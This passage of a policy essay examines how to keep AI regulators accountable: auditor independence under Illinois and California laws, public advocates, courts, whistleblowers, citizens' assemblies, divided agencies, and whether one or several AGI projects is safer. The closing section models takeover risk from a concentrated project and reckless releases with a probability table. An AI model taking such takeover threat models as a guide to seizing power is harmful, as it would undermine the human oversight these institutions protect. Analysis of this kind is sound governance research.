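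AI audits would be harder to re-check than chimney measurements, which should be similar whenever two engineers measure correctly. Two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and paying them for agreement could teach them to guess each other's answers. Re-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

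### Who picks and pays the AI auditor

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it covers developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the audits begin in 2028. The developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

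The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if its framework set a low standard. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can stop her from copying them or taking notes. The state receives a redacted report, and an official who doubted it would have little to check it against without going back to the developer.

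California signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors more than audits. Under SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risks, and can suspend them for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, but they may want to, because a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. In the hospital case, an audit could help either the developer or the families in court, depending on what it found.

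An earlier version of SB 813, described by the California State Assembly, would have set up a standing commission to write safety standards. The final law leaves the job to an existing agency, which must hear from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. The bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for a year after the audit, but legislators weakened this rule, and the final version only bars them from seeking one during the audit.

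At the federal level, two legislators have circulated a draft under which the government would license auditors and developers would hire them, DLA Piper (2026) reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is less demanding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Each company promises to maintain controls on its models and to have an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee check those controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing.

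| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | A lottery | A central fund | A fifth of readings |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | None required |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | None required |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | None required |

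Some laboratories have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who works beside the engineers can notice things that never reach a report, such as a test that the team repeated until the model passed. But Kwak's work on cultural capture suggests that this daily contact may lead her to see things as they do. If the laboratory can ask her to leave, she is also in a weaker position than Gujarat's assigned auditors. Fixed postings of about six months, with a different evaluator each time, would help with both problems.

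A legislature could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a lottery would match them with qualified auditors who had no recent ties to them. The AI authority should not choose the auditors, because an audit of a model may also show that the authority was wrong to approve it. The main obstacle is the supply of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical skill and the independence that Illinois demands. If only six firms qualify and four have recently advised the developer, the lottery can choose between only two.

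### Auditing the officials

An AI authority needs auditors of its own. Brazil's lottery of municipal audits, which showed how voters respond to bad news about a mayor, also shows how audits affect officials later. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely. Using a model of politicians' choices, they attribute most of the reduction in corruption to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

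Puerto Rico's municipal audits had a less lasting effect. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found much less corruption where an audit came out before an election. Mayors in those towns won re-election more often, but the next audits found no less corruption there than elsewhere. Voters had apparently chosen politicians who behaved well when they expected a report and became corrupt again afterwards.

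The two studies use different measures in different places, so they can be compared only loosely. One plausible reading is that mayors stay careful for longer if they fear prosecutors, who can act in any year. An audit of an AI authority would then do more good if the auditor could pass evidence of crimes directly to a prosecutor. Even in Brazil, the reduction was only 8 per cent.

A public audit office would need to examine only a random sample of approvals. Suppose an authority approves 40 models a year, 8 of them on doubtful grounds, and the audit office draws 5 of the 40 by lot. It has a 69 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the doubtful ones. The head of the authority cannot know which files will be drawn, so she has to keep all of them in order. Sampling works only if the auditors can read what they draw, including secret test results.

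### An advocate with a right to the file

An auditor reports what she finds but does not argue for anyone. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more partisan check in *Tripartism* (1991). They would give a public-interest group access to all the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations with firms, and the same right to take a firm to court. A firm that wanted lenient treatment would have to win over the group as well as the officials.

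The firm might win over the public interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had grown too friendly with the industry. A group could also be too hostile and hold up harmless models to please its members. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this risk because the group could only argue and sue, not decide.

American utility regulation provides the closest test. From the 1970s, many states set up public offices to argue for consumers when electricity and telephone companies asked to raise prices. In a 2014 study of electricity cases, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators generally allowed companies lower returns in states with such an office. The office may not explain the whole difference, because states that cared more about low prices may have been more likely to create one.

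Stephen Littlechild found that Florida's public counsel, an advocate for utility customers, often settled directly with the utilities. These settlements produced most of customers' savings from price cuts, and the companies got more flexible accounting in return. Such deals are easier to reach over prices, where two sides can compromise on a figure, than over whether an AI model is safe to release.

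William Gormley's *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* (1983) found that official advocates had most influence on technically complex questions, while volunteer groups did better on simple ones. AI evaluations are among the most complex subjects of regulation, which favours a professional office. No household would fight over the $2 it lost in the earlier example of shorter testing, but a levy of five cents on each of the 100 million households would raise $5 million, enough to pay for a small team of lawyers and engineers to represent them all.

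Private groups are harder to fund. Wisconsin and Illinois created citizens' utility boards and let them recruit members through leaflets in utility bills. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled in a California case that a state could not force a utility to carry a consumer group's message, which took away the boards' cheapest way of finding members. California now makes utilities pay the costs of groups whose evidence contributes substantially to a decision. An AI law could do the same, but groups would still need enough money to cover their costs until they were repaid.

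People can have an advocate even when the evidence is secret. In some British security cases, a lawyer with clearance, called a special advocate, sees the evidence on behalf of someone who cannot. After reading it, she generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person, so she can miss an innocent explanation that only he could give. This restriction would harm the families in the hospital case less, because their advocate would mainly compare what the evaluators wrote with what the authority decided.

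### Courts and people on the inside

A court can order an authority to hand over a file without relying on its goodwill. But American courts are more open to firms that complain of too much regulation than to citizens who complain of too little. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), however, the Court let states challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, because the statute specified what the agency had to consider.

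The wording of an AI law could therefore decide whether the families get a hearing. If the law says that the authority "may" test a model for cyberattack risks, a judge has little to enforce. If it says that the authority must do so before approval, and lets injured people sue when it doesn't, the judge has a standard to apply. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gives people this kind of right against the environmental regulator. By contrast, only the state's attorney general can enforce Illinois's AI law, so victims cannot enforce it themselves if the attorney general does nothing. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

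Courts also act slowly, and only on evidence that someone has found. Insiders often find it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, which is especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry and 14 per cent elsewhere. Most of the employees whom the study could name lost their jobs or saw their duties change significantly after speaking up. The study found no sign that health care had more frivolous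 suits than other industries, although rewards might encourage weak accusations.

Under the Illinois law, people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report a danger to the state without retaliation. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might not be covered. A large developer must also give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on how it is handling them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced whistleblower protection among the features that distinguish the law from similar state laws. California's AB 1405 stops audit firms from punishing their own staff for reporting wrongdoing.

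These laws protect people at companies, but an official at an AI authority would need protection too. In the hospital case, the evaluator who wrote the forty-page report knows best what her superiors ignored. American officials can usually take such complaints to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the department. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so an evaluator might want a second route that no president controls, such as a congressional committee with staff who hold security clearances.

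### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens drawn by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make a recommendation or a decision. Organisers usually write to thousands of random households and draw the members from those who reply, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. The match is never perfect, because everyone who replies has some interest in taking part.

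Choosing legislators by lot removes the main route by which money reaches them, because they have no campaign to fund and don't face a primary or seek a second term. Leading the Future could spend about $8 million against Alex Bores because he was a candidate. It could not have threatened someone whom a computer picked at random a month before she started work, and it would gain little by befriending her afterwards.

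A larger random group is also more likely to reflect the majority view. If 40 per cent of the public favour quick approvals, a random group of 12 people has a 16 per cent chance of having a majority in favour, while a group of 100 has less than a 2 per cent chance.

Venice also used lot, choosing its doge from 1268 in alternating rounds of lot and voting so that no family could arrange the result. But the first draw was made among members of the Great Council, and once the council closed its membership to most other families, the system only protected the noble families from one another. An assembly overseeing AI would have the same limitation if its members were drawn from a list of approved experts.

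Money can still influence the organisers and the witnesses. In 2023 Meta sponsored a forum in which more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Independent researchers helped run it, but a company that sponsors a forum can influence the questions and ignore the answers. For instance, participants could have had strong views on whether Meta should release a model's weights but no chance to discuss it.

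The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed for AI, ranks arrangements by how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. At low levels, the process only informs the organisation's decision. At higher levels, the process makes binding decisions, and towards the top it also controls which questions come up and how people decide them. The framework treats the quality of the process separately, because a fair and well-informed assembly can still have no power.

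Most AI assemblies so far have been near the bottom of this scale, and their effects have varied:

- In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute held two citizens' juries on whether AI should have to explain its decisions. Jurors cared more about accuracy than explanation in medicine, and more about explanation in areas such as recruitment. The regulator's later guidance told organisations to fit explanations to the context.
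- In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants did not deliberate together. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on disability rights, to the list that guides its commercial models.
- In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 citizens drawn by lot to discuss AI during its presidency of the EU Council. Negotiators had already agreed the EU's AI Act in December, so the panel came too late to affect it.
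- In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly of about 450 people on AI-generated scam advertisements. A law passed that July made large platforms verify who was paying for ads, as participants had wanted.

Taiwan's assembly produced the most impressive result, but the government was already looking for ways to stop the scams. The assembly may have helped ministers pass something they wanted anyway.

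Critics have long warned about consulting citizens without giving them power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed this as tokenism, because those who hold power can listen and then carry on as before. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account.

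In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and in 2018 two thirds of voters approved a change to the constitution. The assembly's recommendation led to the public vote but did not decide the outcome.

Giving citizens' assemblies more power would bring another problem. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if an assembly's decisions were binding, everyone outside it would have to defer to it blindly. They did not choose its members and cannot vote them out, so by Bovens's definition it would itself be unaccountable.

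An AI authority could instead answer to a citizens' assembly. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens drawn by lot since 2019. The council chooses topics for larger assemblies and tracks their proposals, which the regional parliament must debate, giving reasons for any it rejects. A similar council could call in the head of the AI authority each year, question her about a few approvals and refer poor answers to the legislature. The council could not dismiss her, so the arrangement would still depend on legislators caring about its findings.

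Members would also depend on others to explain the evidence, as American grand juries do. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret, can demand documents and decide whether to charge someone with a crime. In 2010 US attorneys prosecuted about 162,000 federal cases, and grand juries refused to bring charges in only 11. Prosecutors drop many weak cases beforehand, but they also decide what the jurors hear. An AI council would need an advocate to present the other side.

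Other critics think assemblies cannot replace organised groups. Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright argued in 2003 that collaboration between citizens and officials tends to favour those who are already strong unless someone can mobilise "countervailing power". An assembly's members go home when it ends, but a union or a patients' association can still organise a strike or a protest if officials quietly drop the recommendation two years later. OpenAI's employees briefly had that kind of power when they objected to a $25 million political gift from Greg Brockman, which he later withdrew.

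Organised groups have to please their members, so they are less representative than an assembly chosen by a good lottery, and some of them are industry lobbies. An assembly seems better suited to finding out what an informed public would accept, such as how much risk to run for faster medical research, but organised groups are better at making sure somebody acts on the answer.

### Splitting the authority's powers

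A legislature could also divide the work of writing the rules, inspecting the models and punishing violations among different bodies. The US government has split agencies before when their tasks conflicted. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law gave the two jobs to different agencies. The Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore oil and policed rig safety. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010.

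Accident investigation has the strongest case for being separated from the authority. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot make rules, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. The board can therefore say that the regulator made a mistake without criticising its own decision. In the hospital case, a similar board would investigate both how the criminals used the model and why the authority had approved it.

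Splitting inspection between two bodies can make collusion harder. In a 1999 article, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended the earlier model of hidden test results to separate regulators. If each regulator knows only part of what the firm wants to hide, neither can fully protect it, and the firm has to strike a deal with each without knowing how the other deal will turn out.

Requiring both bodies to approve a model holds up more safe models and makes responsibility less clear. Suppose each body wrongly passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly holds up a safe one just as often, independently of the other. Requiring both approvals cuts the first error to 4 per cent but raises the second to 36 per cent. After the hospital attack, each body could say that it had relied on the other, and voters who already struggle to connect a harm with an office-holder would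 have to work out how far each agency was to blame.

American banking shows what can go wrong when firms can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, so it lost income when one left. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office's supervision in 2007, shortly before the company collapsed in the housing crash. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

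Better evidence comes from banks that could not choose their supervisor. State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which let Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compare their ratings of the same banks in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. This supports central regulation, because local officials seem to have been more worried about local consequences. It also supports having two inspectors, because nobody would have noticed the leniency if only state supervisors had inspected the banks.

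AI regulation in the United States already varies somewhat by state. California and New York required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois then also required audits. If a federal law had set the rules for every state earlier, there might have been no audits to learn from. The Illinois law also lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, so the state can keep its own rules without making companies comply twice.

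### One project or several

Some researchers think a single centre for the most powerful AI is too dangerous to build. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), argue that merging the leading laboratories would remove the rivals who can now expose and resist one another. They think a merger could help or hurt both in the race with China and in preventing the theft of models, but they see the concentration of power as a clear drawback. Safeguards for a merged project would depend on the people running it, and there might be nobody outside with a comparable system to check their claims.

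In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies keeping powerful AI in a few hands create single points of failure, and they would rather make society resilient. In the hospital case, that would mean replacing the old computer networks, which would also protect patients from models that no regulator had seen. Their argument is weaker for threats that defenders cannot prepare for in time, and it depends on their view that AI will spread through the economy slowly.

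The case against dividing power among several AI projects starts from the risk that they will race each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each move faster by taking less care. The first to finish wins, and the less care it took, the higher the risk of disaster for everyone. Adding teams generally increased the danger. Letting teams know each other's progress did too, since a team that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This second result weakens the case for using transparency to calm rival projects.

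Having several projects also creates more chances for someone to misjudge a risk. If five governments can each permit the release of a dangerous model's weights, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic judge decides for everyone.

Suppose, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's crude model, that each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to seize power and that a takeover needs all of them to want it. Suppose also that each project has a 5 per cent chance of a reckless release, and that all these chances are independent.

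| Arrangement | Takeover | At least one reckless release | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, one leader | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Two rival projects | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| Three rival projects | 0.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Eight rival projects | Almost 0 | 34% | 34% |
| One project, three leaders who must all agree to seize it | 0.8% | 5% | 6% |

With these numbers, two rival projects are safer than either one or eight. If the chance of a reckless release is 1 per cent, the safest number is three. The table understates the risk of dispersal by leaving out the race between projects, which would make each one more reckless as their number grew. It also counts a takeover and a reckless release as equally bad, though a takeover might last for generations and some releases would do limited damage.

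The last row combines a single decision about release with several people who can stop a takeover. This is roughly what MacAskill and Hadshar want from a coalition of democracies, and what Belfield wants from a joint project with allied governments. The protection against a takeover depends on the leaders staying independent of one another. If one country hosts all the computers and employs most of the staff, its leader may not need the other two, and the risk of a takeover rises back towards 20 per cent.
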